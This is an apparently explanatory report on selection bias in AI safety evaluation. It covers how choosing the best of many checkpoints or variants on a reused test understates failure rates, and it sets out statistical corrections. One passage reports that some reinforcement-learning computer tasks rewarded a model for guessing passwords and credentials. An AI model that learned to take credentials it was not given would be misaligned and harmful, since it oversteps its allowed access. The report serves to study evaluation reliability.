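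Jeffares and colleagues use these weights to measure complexity, not to estimate error. To calculate their effective number of parameters, they sum the squared weights in each prediction, average the sums over a chosen set of inputs, and multiply by n. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, this number kept rising on the training images as the network grew wider, but on test images it fell once the network was large enough to reproduce its training data. Curth and colleagues had found a similar difference in linear regression, decision trees and boosting. Complexity measured at the training inputs, as in Cp, can therefore rise while complexity at new inputs falls.

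### Other quantities called degrees of freedom

Some recent papers report effective degrees of freedom for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but they use the term for other quantities. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) gives 16 to 26 for the Qwen3 and Gemma models and about 50 for LLaMA. These numbers describe how many directions the model's keys effectively occupy. Keys are internal vectors that help determine which earlier words the model attends to.

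*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses the term for the intrinsic dimension of GPT-2's internal representations, which it estimates from the distances between neighbouring points. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tracks the complexity of small transformers with the local learning coefficient, which roughly describes how the loss changes as the weights move away from a trained solution.

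None of these quantities is a covariance between training responses and their fitted values, so none belongs in Cp. If a developer with 10,000 examples used LLaMA's 50 as the degrees of freedom, the penalty would be 0.01σ². The correct penalty for a model that has memorised its responses is 2σ², 200 times as much. Nobody seems to have published degrees of freedom in Efron's sense for a fine-tuned language model.

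### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Statisticians have also changed the definition so that it refers to new inputs. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, start from the weights that a linear procedure gives to the training responses when it predicts at a new input. For a model that reproduces its training data, their measure is

new-input df = n/2 + (n/2) × E[sum of the squared weights]

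where the average is over new inputs. A prediction that copies a single response has squared weights that add up to 1, while averaging two responses equally gives 0.5 and passes on less noise.

Suppose the agronomist has one predictor and joins up the observed yields in various ways. Cp gives every such curve an error of 2σ². Luan and colleagues' measure separates them, and multiplying it by 2σ²/n gives the error on new inputs due to noise:

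| Rule between the observed points | New-input df / n | Error due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest response | 1.00 | 2.00σ² |
| Straight lines | 0.83 | 1.67σ² |
| Smooth curve of degree 3 | 0.93 | 1.86σ² |
| Smooth curve of degree 11 | 1.62 | 3.24σ² |

The last two rows come from an example with 21 evenly spaced points. The degree-11 curve swings widely between some of them, which magnifies the noise.

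The measure leaves out error from the curve having the wrong shape between the points, so an error estimate needs a separate term for it. For least squares, Luan and colleagues found that one such estimate could turn negative when the number of coefficients was close to the number of observations, and they had to correct it. More importantly for a fine-tuned network, the measure is defined only for linear procedures.

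Patil and colleagues' definition of degrees of freedom applies to any model because it is based on the gap between the model's training error and its error on new inputs. The model's degrees of freedom are the number of predictors that would give least squares the same gap. With 100 observations and noise variance 1, least squares with 50 predictors has an expected training error of 0.50 and an expected error of 2.02 on new inputs, a gap of 1.52. A network with zero training error and an error of 1.52 on new inputs has the same gap, so it has 50 degrees of freedom by this definition, compared with 100 by the classical one.

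This lets a developer compare models that Cp cannot distinguish. In a simulation by Patil and colleagues with 100 observations and up to 300 predictors, the model that predicted best reproduced its training data but had fairly few degrees of freedom for new inputs. But the 50 in the example was calculated from the 1.52, and Patil and colleagues say they presume an estimate of prediction error to obtain the degrees of freedom. A developer would have to get that estimate elsewhere, most simply by testing the network on held-out data.

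## How much choosing on a held-out safety set lowers the reported failure rate

If a developer scores one finished checkpoint on prompts it never trained on, its failure rate there is an unbiased estimate of its rate on further prompts of the same kind, with no need for a degrees-of-freedom correction. Cp corrects for the influence of each noisy response on its own fitted value. The weights of a frozen checkpoint do not depend on the test prompts, so that influence is zero, and so is the correct penalty.

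A developer who scores 50 checkpoints on the same prompts and releases the one with the lowest failure rate has fitted a single parameter to the test set. The parameter is the checkpoint's index, a whole number from 1 to 50, and the lowest failure rate is the training error of that fit.

Cp would add almost no penalty for one parameter. The noise comes from which prompts are in the test, and a single verdict has variance σ² = θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true failure rate. If θ = 2% and there are 1,000 prompts, the penalty 2σ²p/n is 2 × 0.0196 × 1/1,000, or 0.004 percentage points. Selection can lower the reported failure rate below the true rate by more than 200 times that amount.

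### The fifty checkpoints solved

In the running example every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 2%. Let us assume for now that they fail independently of one another. The standard error of each observed rate is then

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.44 percentage points

The lowest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, that is about 1.0 point, so the developer would publish a rate of about 1.0% for a model that fails 2% of the time. The exact binomial calculation gives an average lowest count of 10.8 failures, or about 1.1%. This is slightly higher because counts of rare events extend further above their mean than below it.

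If the developer computes an exact 95% confidence interval as though the selected checkpoint had been the only one tested, the interval contains the true failure rate of 2% in only 36% of repetitions.

Cp would give the right correction here only if the single index counted as about 235 degrees of freedom. The mismatch also grows with the size of the test, because the Cp penalty shrinks as 1/n and the selection optimism only as 1/√n. In the regression with 50 noise predictors, the bias per observation shrank as 1/n because all the candidate models converge on the same predictions as data are added. Finished checkpoints, however, continue to fail on different prompts from one another no matter how many prompts the developer adds.

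### Shared failures and real differences

Unlike these, real checkpoints share many of their failures, and some are truly better than others. To allow for both, we can split each observed failure rate into four parts: the average true rate of all the checkpoints, this checkpoint's true deviation from that average, the luck that all the checkpoints share because they face the same prompts, and this checkpoint's own luck.

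The shared luck moves every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which checkpoint wins. If the checkpoints' errors have correlation ρ and each observed rate has standard error s, the standard deviation of a checkpoint's own luck is

e = s√(1 − ρ)

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true rates. The developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest sum of true deviation and own luck, a sum whose standard deviation is √(τ² + e²). If everything is roughly normal, a share e²/(τ² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average is luck, which gives

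selection optimism = κ × e² / √(τ² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of as many independent standard normal draws as there are checkpoints. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same expression for language models that propose changes to their own instructions, and trace it to older results on selection under noise. For 10, 50 and 1,000 checkpoints κ is 1.54, 2.25 and 3.24, so twenty times as many checkpoints raise the optimism by less than half. The common shortcut √(2 ln m) for m checkpoints is too high at these numbers. It gives 2.80 for 50.

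With 50 checkpoints, 1,000 prompts and an average true rate of 2%, the formula gives these rounded values:

| Checkpoints | Winner's reported rate | Winner's true rate | Selection optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 1.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 points |
| Equally good, correlation 0.8 | 1.55% | 2.00% | 0.45 points |
| True rates vary by 0.44 points, independent errors | 0.59% | 1.30% | 0.70 points |
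| True rates vary by 0.44 points, correlation 0.8 | 0.91% | 1.09% | 0.18 points |

At a correlation of 0.8, when one checkpoint fails on a prompt, another also fails on it about 80% of the time. Two such checkpoints disagree on about 8 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 39 if their errors were independent. Only these disagreements can make one checkpoint look better than the other, so a developer who keeps the verdict on every prompt can calculate e from them.

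In the third row, the chosen checkpoint is truly 0.70 points better than the average checkpoint, but its published rate makes it look 1.41 points better. When the true differences between checkpoints are large compared with the noise, most of the apparent gain is real and the optimism shrinks.

The correlation never quite reaches 1, even for identical weights, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. That range includes changes between temperatures and between refusal and partial compliance, so it overstates the noise in a test with fixed settings. For the Llama model, the verdict on a single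 response matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time with the randomness switched off and 90.3% at the highest temperature.

A checkpoint that always fails on 1% of prompts and fails half the time on another 2% would have a failure rate of 2%, but two test runs of the same weights would have a correlation of only about 0.74. If a developer tested this unchanged checkpoint 50 times on fresh responses to the same prompts and published the lowest result, the reported failure rate would be about 0.5 percentage points too low.

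Checkpoints from separate training runs probably share fewer failures than neighbouring checkpoints from one run, and their true failure rates may differ more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two data sets. Harmfulness scores differed even between runs that differed only in random seed. The size of such effects depended on the base model, the data and the number of passes through it, so a developer cannot use a value of τ from someone else's experiment.

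### Rare failures

Selection optimism is most serious, relative to the error itself, when failures are rare. For equally good and independent checkpoints, the share of the true rate that goes missing is roughly κ divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. With 50 checkpoints and 1,000 prompts, exact calculations give:

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Average reported rate of the winner | Share of the true rate missing |
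|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 17.2% | 14% |
| 2% | 20 | 1.1% | 46% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.0% | almost 100% |

In the last row, the developer will almost certainly report zero failures. Each checkpoint has a 13.5% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts, so the chance that at least one of the 50 passes them all is 99.9%. The normal formula doesn't work here because it would give a negative failure rate. The expected number of failures matters, not the number of prompts, so at a failure rate of 0.2% a developer would need 10,000 prompts to match the middle row.

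Published safety tests are often smaller than this. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. Nothing suggests that the company picked the model for this score, but choosing among many checkpoints could easily produce such a result. A model that fails on 1% of such requests has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. With 50 independent checkpoints that each have this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes all 300 is 92%.

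Another of the company's tests has 112 harmful tasks on a computer, and Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of them. If the true failure rate is 20%, the standard error with 112 tasks is 3.8 points, and the best of 50 equally good, independent checkpoints would look 8.5 points safer than it is. A third test repeats each of 61 harmful coding requests ten times. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's responses, but not the luck of which 61 requests the testers wrote.

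### Measured selection optimism in fine-tuning

The formula needs values for ρ and τ, but researchers can also measure the optimism directly by choosing a checkpoint on half of the test questions and scoring it on the other half. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) did this in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* for 75 fine-tuning runs with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints each. Their tasks were mathematics and commonsense questions, not safety.

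The checkpoint that scored best on half of the questions was, on that half, an average of 1.33 percentage points more accurate than the final checkpoint of its run. On the other half, its lead was 0.05 points. The difference between these leads is the selection optimism, which is 1.29 points when calculated from unrounded figures (95% interval 1.01 to 1.59). Almost all of the apparent gain was therefore luck, although the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points.

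The optimism would probably have been larger if the checkpoints had made independent errors. For example, eleven such checkpoints, each with an expected accuracy of 70% on 660 questions, would give an average optimism of 2.8 points. This comparison is rough because the halves in the experiment ranged from 250 to 2,000 questions, but it fits the expectation that checkpoints from one run share many of their mistakes.

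In the same experiments, a developer who committed in advance to releasing the final checkpoint would have avoided selection optimism and given up very little. When Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints on separate validation questions, the winner did not clearly beat the final checkpoint. With 1,024 validation questions, the gain was 0.09 points and its interval included zero. Choosing by validation loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts reference answers, was 0.96 points worse than taking the final checkpoint in the same experiment.

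It is uncertain whether this carries over to safety, because further training can change refusals and accuracy in different ways. The final checkpoint may be clearly less safe than an earlier one. The optimism can also be too small to notice, as it was in the earlier check with eight checkpoints and 100 prompts.

### When test results steer the training

All of these calculations assume that the developer looks at the scores once, at the end. In practice, a bad score on an early checkpoint may lead the developer to add training examples, change the data mix or adjust the settings, and then rerun the test. The saved checkpoints then don't show the full extent of the search, because different scores would have led to different checkpoints.

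A developer might try ten changes to the training data, one at a time, none of which affects the true failure rate. Each would still change the verdict on about 4 of the 1,000 test prompts, in random directions. If the developer releases the model with the single best-looking change, the reported rate is about 0.3 percentage points too low. If the developer instead combines every change that seemed to help, and their effects add up, the reported rate is about 0.8 points too low. Combining the changes requires only one more model, but that model could have been any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With fifty changes, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, the same as the number of subsets of 50 predictors.

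*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment of this kind. An analyst measures how strongly individual attributes correlate with the outcome on held-out data, then evaluates a classifier on the same data, and so overfits to it. Cross-validation and the bootstrap do not help if the analyst still chooses the attributes and judges the final classifier on the same data.

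The theoretical guarantees also become much weaker when each model may depend on earlier scores. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if an analyst fixes k models before seeing any scores on n test examples, the gap between test error and true error grows at most in proportion to √(log k / n). If the models may depend on earlier scores, the worst-case gap can grow in proportion to √(k/n), and the guarantee is uninformative once k reaches n. Going from 50 to 5,000 models raises the first bound by about half and the second tenfold.

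Keeping a change only when the score improves causes bias even if the developer tries just one. If the change makes the model worse by exactly one standard error of the comparison, the test still shows an improvement 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that in those cases the measured effect is too favourable by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the harmful change looks like a modest gain.

Hu and Tang also had small Qwen models rewrite the instructions for a task over up to 20 rounds, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a set of questions reused every round. They measured true accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions. After the first rewrite, between 61% and 96% of the proposals failed to improve on the current instructions. In a preregistered study, the final score on the reused set was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy when the reused set had 16 questions, and 1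 to 5 points above it when the set had 256.

However, the errors did not simply add up from round to round. With 16 questions, the measured gain from replacing instructions that had won an earlier round was too high by 5.2 points on average, while the formula for fresh questions predicts 9.7. One likely reason is that the current instructions had won partly by luck on the same questions, which made them hard to beat. The same effect might limit the bias for a developer who compares each new checkpoint with the best one so far, but it could also make the developer reject checkpoints that are truly better.

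### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Researchers have reused the same test sets for years, so any harm from reuse should be visible by now. In the best-known check, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the smaller CIFAR-10, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell significantly on the new sets, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If later models had merely adapted to the old test, their gains should have shrunk on the new one. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

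Kaggle, which runs prediction competitions, provides a second case. Competitors see their scores on a public test set while they work, but a separate set decides the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) called these competitions clear evidence of overfitting through reuse. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports.

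One explanation, given in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that the competing models are similar, which the formula represents as the correlation ρ. The paper also cites a proof that better guarantees are possible when analysts check only whether they have beaten the previous best. Another explanation is that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit than tests with two. Most safety tests lack this protection because each verdict is either acceptable or a failure.

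The formula itself predicts that selection has little effect on ImageNet. With 50,000 test images and an error rate of 25%, the standard error is 0.19 points. Even if we chose the best scorer from 1,000 equally good, independent models, its measured error would be only 0.6 points too low, or a fortieth of its true error. On a safety test with 1,000 prompts, selection can make a 2% failure rate look like 1%. The ImageNet result is therefore reassuring for large tests with common errors, but it is little evidence about small tests with rare ones.

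A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee that the winner's reported score is accurate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed many automated searches for good training settings and found that in about 60% of them, further tuning never led to a choice that was actually worse. This helps a developer decide whether to keep searching, but the winning score in those searches could still be too good.

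### Private variants on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which companies could choose which scores to publish. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. The leaderboard's organisers let some companies test several unreleased variants in private and publish the score of only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants that Meta tested this way between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

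To see how much luck alone could change a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

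The 17-point gap is well within the noise. The published margins were about ±21 points, so if these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11. By the formula, the best of 27 equally good, independent variants would score a little over 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The simulated variants also differ in true quality, so part of any such gain comes from choosing a better model rather than from bias. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so their study does not establish how much Meta gained.

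Private testing also gives a company more of the users' prompts, which it can train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Testing on fresh prompts from the same leaderboard would not reveal this adaptation, because the model really has become better at them. The problem is that test prompts differ from real requests, which is a separate issue from selection optimism.

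Keeping the test prompts secret prevents that kind of training, but *SOTA or Luck?* points out that selection optimism persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise.

### What developers disclose

For the largest models, outsiders can rarely tell how many checkpoints the developer chose from. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) give results for the final snapshot unless otherwise stated. In the September card's alignment assessment, Anthropic says it tested the model continuously throughout post-training, the stage that includes safety tuning.

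The company also says that, except where marked, these tests do not share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training, and that many cover behaviour that training does not directly target. This separation protects against fitting optimism, but test results could still influence which snapshot becomes the final one. The card's passages on snapshots and continuous testing do not explain how the company chooses it.

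Reporting the final snapshot avoids selection only if the decision to stop training did not depend on the scores. Suppose a developer keeps training until a snapshot fails on at most 15 of the 1,000 prompts. If every snapshot has a true failure rate of 2% and they fail independently, the developer will need 6.5 snapshots on average, and the last one's measured rate will average 1.34%. This example quantifies the "lucky roll" objection to the Claude 4 system card.

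The 2026 card shows that Anthropic used its findings to change training. Some of the simulated computer tasks used in reinforcement learning rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, so Anthropic audited all the tasks of this type and removed the affected ones from future runs. Developers should fix such faults, and doing so may well make later models safer, but if Anthropic measures the improvement with the tests that revealed the fault, it is reusing them adaptively. To estimate the resulting bias, an outsider would need to know how many snapshots Anthropic scored, how often their verdicts differed, and which results led to changes.

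Selection can also make a failure rate too high. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 successful attacks that people had devised in its competitions. The models targeted in those competitions tend to do worse on it than other models, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. A newer model can look safer than its predecessor just because the prompts weren't chosen for defeating it. Anthropic therefore leaves the models from those competitions out of its comparison.

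Smaller projects sometimes document in full how they chose a checkpoint. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built primarily for Tamil, describes a selection plan that failed. The team fixed its selection rule before the pilot runs. A checkpoint was eligible if it translated about as well as an earlier one, gave clean answers to test questions about its identity and about personal crises, and used software tools at least as well as before. The team would then take the earliest eligible checkpoint within two points of the best chat score.

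No checkpoint qualified, so the team waived one identity question, which the released model still gets wrong. The waiver led to the checkpoint at step 700. A manual review found that some earlier failures had gone and new ones had appeared, and the first author then chose that checkpoint for release. The report lists five departures from the written plans, including the waiver and the release decision, and states that its development results "are not independent tests".

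## Estimates that account for the choice of checkpoint

A developer who has released the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate can test it on new prompts or correct the old result for the choice of checkpoint. Testing on new prompts requires the fewest assumptions, but writing good prompts and grading the responses takes time, so statisticians have also developed several corrections.

### A fresh test set, opened once

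The developer runs only the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts that were not used in training or in the choice. The failure rate on these prompts is an unbiased estimate of the rate on further prompts of the same kind, no matter how many checkpoints the developer compared or how they searched. In the running example, where the true rate is 2%, an estimate from 1,000 fresh prompts has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Ordinary confidence limits are also valid. If the checkpoint fails on 20 of the 1,000 prompts, the exact 95% upper limit is 2.9%.

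To get an honest estimate, a developer with only 1,000 prompts in total has to divide them between choosing a checkpoint and testing it. With 500 for each, the standard error of the final estimate rises to 0.63 points, and the chosen checkpoint is slightly less safe on average. If the checkpoints' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.44 points and their errors are independent, choosing on 500 prompts gives a checkpoint with an average true failure rate of 1.43%, compared with 1.30% when choosing on all 1,000.

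The method fails when the developer uses the fresh test more than once. If the developer tests two equally good checkpoints and publishes the lower error, that figure is 0.25 points too low on average. The same kind of bias returns if the developer resumes training after a bad result and tests the next checkpoint on the same prompts.

### A bound that holds for every candidate

Without fresh prompts, the developer can still publish an honest upper limit. Consider first a checkpoint fixed in advance that passes all 1,000 prompts. Its 95% upper limit is the failure rate θ at which a clean pass would have a probability of only 5%:

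(1 − θ)^1,000 = 0.05, so θ = 0.30%

When the developer picks the best of 50 checkpoints, all 50 limits need to hold, so that the winner's limit holds whichever checkpoint wins. A simple way to do this is to allow each limit a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance that any of the 50 is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the checkpoints share failures. Replacing 0.05 with 0.001 in the equation raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.69%.

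The same method works when there are failures. In the running example, the winner typically fails on 11 prompts. The ordinary upper limit for 11 failures is 1.8%, which is below the true rate of 2%. The limit that allows for 50 candidates is about 2.5%. With the same number of failures, a smaller test gives much higher limits. A model that passes all 300 prompts, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in Anthropic's election test, has an upper limit of 1.0% if the developer chose it in advance and 2.3% if it was the best of 50.

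The number of candidates has only a modest effect on the limit. With 5,000 checkpoints and no failures in 1,000 prompts, the limit is 1.14%. The method also covers a search steered by test results, provided the developer can say in advance which models the search could produce. If the developer may keep or drop each of ten training changes, there are 1,024 possible models and the limit is 0.99%. With fifty such changes, there are about 10¹⁵ possible models and the limit is 3.7%, even though the developer trains only a few of them. The count must include every checkpoint that could have been chosen, so a developer who leaves out abandoned runs will publish a limit that is too low.

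The limit can be needlessly high. If all 50 checkpoints fail on exactly the same prompts, choosing among them introduces no bias and a limit of 0.30% would have been correct, but the calculation still gives 0.69%. It is also an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. A developer with many candidates may get a lower limit by splitting the prompts. With 500 fresh prompts and no failures, the limit is 0.60%. If no failures appear, an even split gives a lower 95% limit than full reuse when there are more than 20 candidates.

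### Shrinking the winner towards the group

Part of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is luck, and a developer who can estimate that part can remove it:

corrected rate = group average + τ² / (τ² + e²) × (winner's rate − group average)

As before, τ is the standard deviation of the true failure rates, and e is the standard deviation of the chance error specific to each checkpoint. If all the checkpoints are equally good, τ is zero and the winner's estimate is the group average, which is correct. When τ and e are both 0.44 points, the best of 50 checkpoints typically has a measured failure rate of 0.59%, compared with a group average of 2%. Halving that gap gives an estimate of 1.30%, which is also correct on average.

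The method needs no new prompts or training. The developer can calculate e from the verdicts on each prompt, then estimate τ² by subtracting e² from the variance of the observed rates. The result can be badly wrong if the developer treats the checkpoints' errors as independent when they are correlated. With τ at 0.44 points and a correlation of 0.8, the winner's true rate averages 1.09%, but a developer who ignored the correlation would mistake most of the real differences between checkpoints for noise and report 1.82%.

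Shrinkage also assumes that the true rates come from one population of a known shape. Xu and colleagues tested a common version on artificial leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified. This version, which assumes a beta distribution and independent models, removed only 22% of the winner's bias. A likely reason is that the 173 models differed widely in ability, so the fitted population was wide and the method shrank very little, even though the few models competing for first place were close together. A developer who includes early, half-trained checkpoints would probably shrink the winner too little for the same reason.

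### Conditioning on the win

Another approach conditions on the chosen checkpoint having the lowest observed failure rate. If the other checkpoints' rates are held fixed, the chosen checkpoint's rate must be below the runner-up's, so it follows a bell curve cut off at the runner-up's rate. The estimate is the true failure rate at which the checkpoint, given that it was chosen, would be equally likely to score above or below its observed rate.

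Suppose the winner's observed rate is 1.0%, its standard error is 0.44 points, and the errors are normal and independent between checkpoints. Then the estimate depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's observed rate | Estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1.1% | 2.3% |

When the runner-up is far behind, the selected checkpoint would probably have been chosen anyway, and its error estimate needs almost no correction. When the two are close, one failure more or fewer by the runner-up changes the estimate a lot. The last two rows differ by a single failure on 1,000 prompts. Conditional estimates are therefore least stable when checkpoints are hardest to tell apart, which is also when selection optimism is large.

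Xu and colleagues cite *Inference on Winners* (2024), by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, as an example of work that conditions on the selection in this way. They note that the approach needs a separate derivation for each selection procedure. The derivation is manageable when the rule is to pick the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate, but much harder when the choice also depends on helpfulness, cost and a manual review.

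### Repeating the contest on resampled prompts

A bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the choice of checkpoint on prompts drawn at random from the original test. The developer needs a table with one row per prompt and one column per checkpoint. Each resample takes whole rows, which preserves the tendency of checkpoints to fail on the same prompts.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many prompts as the test contains, corrects too little for the choice of checkpoint. If two checkpoints are equally good, any difference between their observed rates is due to chance, but the bootstrap treats that difference as real. It therefore selects one of them in too many resamples and understates how much the original choice depended on chance.

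Xu and colleagues therefore use an m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws only m of the N prompts, with replacement. This makes the noise in the resamples larger than the accidental differences in the original scores. For failure rates, the correction is

adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (winner's original rate − winner's rate in the resample)

where the winner is whichever checkpoint has the lowest rate in that resample. The square root scales the bias back down to the full number of prompts. The developer adds the adjustment to the published rate. (On a leaderboard, where high scores win, it is subtracted.) By default m is N^0.9, or 501 prompts out of 1,000.

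The proof assumes that the candidates fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between groups. If m grows more slowly than N, the bias left after the correction shrinks faster than 1/√N. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization. Real checkpoints are rarely exactly tied, and 501 is not a small fraction of 1,000. The normal approximation shows what this means for the examples with 50 checkpoints, in percentage points:

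| Checkpoints | Selection optimism | Ordinary bootstrap | m-out-of-N bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Equally good, correlation 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| True rates vary by 0.44 points, independent errors | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| True rates vary by 0.44 points, correlation 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

With exact ties, the case the theory covers, the correction is about a fifth too small at this test size. It is about right in the third row and too large in the last. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with two artificial models and 500 tasks. When the true scores differed by half a point, the correction cut the winner's bias from 1.23 points to 0.22. When they differed by ten points, the correction averaged 0.18 points, although the true bias was less than 0.01.

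A smaller m works better when the top candidates are nearly tied and worse when one is clearly ahead, and no general rule gives the right value. In the example with a ten-point gap, reducing m from N^0.9 to N^0.6 raised the unnecessary adjustment to about 0.82 points.

### The leaderboard audit

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 public benchmarks. It lowered the leader's score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven of the benchmarks. The largest adjustment was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which had only 50 tasks for 81 models. The smallest was for WildBench, which had 988 prompts for 63 models. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025. Seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which the later leaders' scores were inflated.

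To check the corrections, they split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored the leader on the other. Without a correction, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points across benchmarks, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the bias of the whole, so these errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards. Some of the smallest tests had much larger errors than the average. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the leader's score was still 3.2 points too high after the correction, while on the 50 airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the correction lowered it 1.6 points too far.

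The artificial leaderboards allow a comparison of several methods, because the true scores are known. The errors for the winner, in percentage points, were:

| Correction | Remaining bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

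The last method is easy to apply. It splits the tasks in half, picks the winner on one half, and measures how much the winner's score drops on the other. It averages this drop over 200 splits, multiplies it by 0.71 because each half has fewer tasks than the full set, and subtracts the result from the score on all the tasks. This removed nearly all the bias, but the adjustment varied more from one leaderboard to the next. Even the best correction left an error of about 1.5 points, mostly from sampling noise, which no correction for selection can remove.

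All these bootstraps treat the prompts as independent draws. Safety prompts often come in families, such as many rewordings of one attack, and then the test contains less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of letting related tasks vary together. Grouping tasks by software project barely changed the adjustment for SWE-bench Verified, but for Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks, grouping raised it from 0.18 to 1.05 points. There were only three groups of telecom tasks, so the 1.05 figure is very rough. The method also treats the list of candidates as fixed, so it does not correct for test results that influenced the training of later checkpoints. It provides no upper limit on the winner's failure rate.

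### SIREN and its soft winner

SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for prompt and program searches, also relies on splitting. It starts when the search is over and the developer has frozen a shortlist of candidates, and it requires a pool of questions that the search never used. The steps are:

1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and an evaluation half.
2. Score every candidate on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
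3. Average the candidates' scores on the evaluation half, using those weights.
4. Repeat with new splits, usually ten in all, and average the results.

A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval by randomly reweighting each question's contribution to the final estimate, including the question's influence on the weights. It does not rerun the search.

Each weight is proportional to exp(accuracy / temperature), where the developer sets the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the best scorer, and a high one spreads it out. SIREN uses these weights because, when two candidates are close, a few questions can abruptly change which one wins, and the bootstrap formula misses the resulting variation. In a simulation with two candidates, nominal 95% intervals for a rule that always picks the top scorer contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With the exponential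 weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

SIREN therefore estimates the performance of a developer who picks a candidate at random using these weights, which can be far from the winner's performance. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, and accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the weights were almost equal. A checkpoint that fails 1% of the time would get only 1.02 times the weight of one that fails 3% of the time. In the example where the winner of 50 has a true failure rate of 1.30%, SIREN's estimate at this temperature would be about 2%, the average of the shortlist.

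When all the candidates are equally good, the distinction disappears and the test is fair. Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 such candidates with 500 questions. The winner's score on the questions used to choose it was 4.0 points too high, while SIREN's estimate was 0.3 points too low. In a similar simulation, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contained its true score only 49% of the time. They also compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and the other with 3. The system with 50 had the higher best score in 94% of trials.

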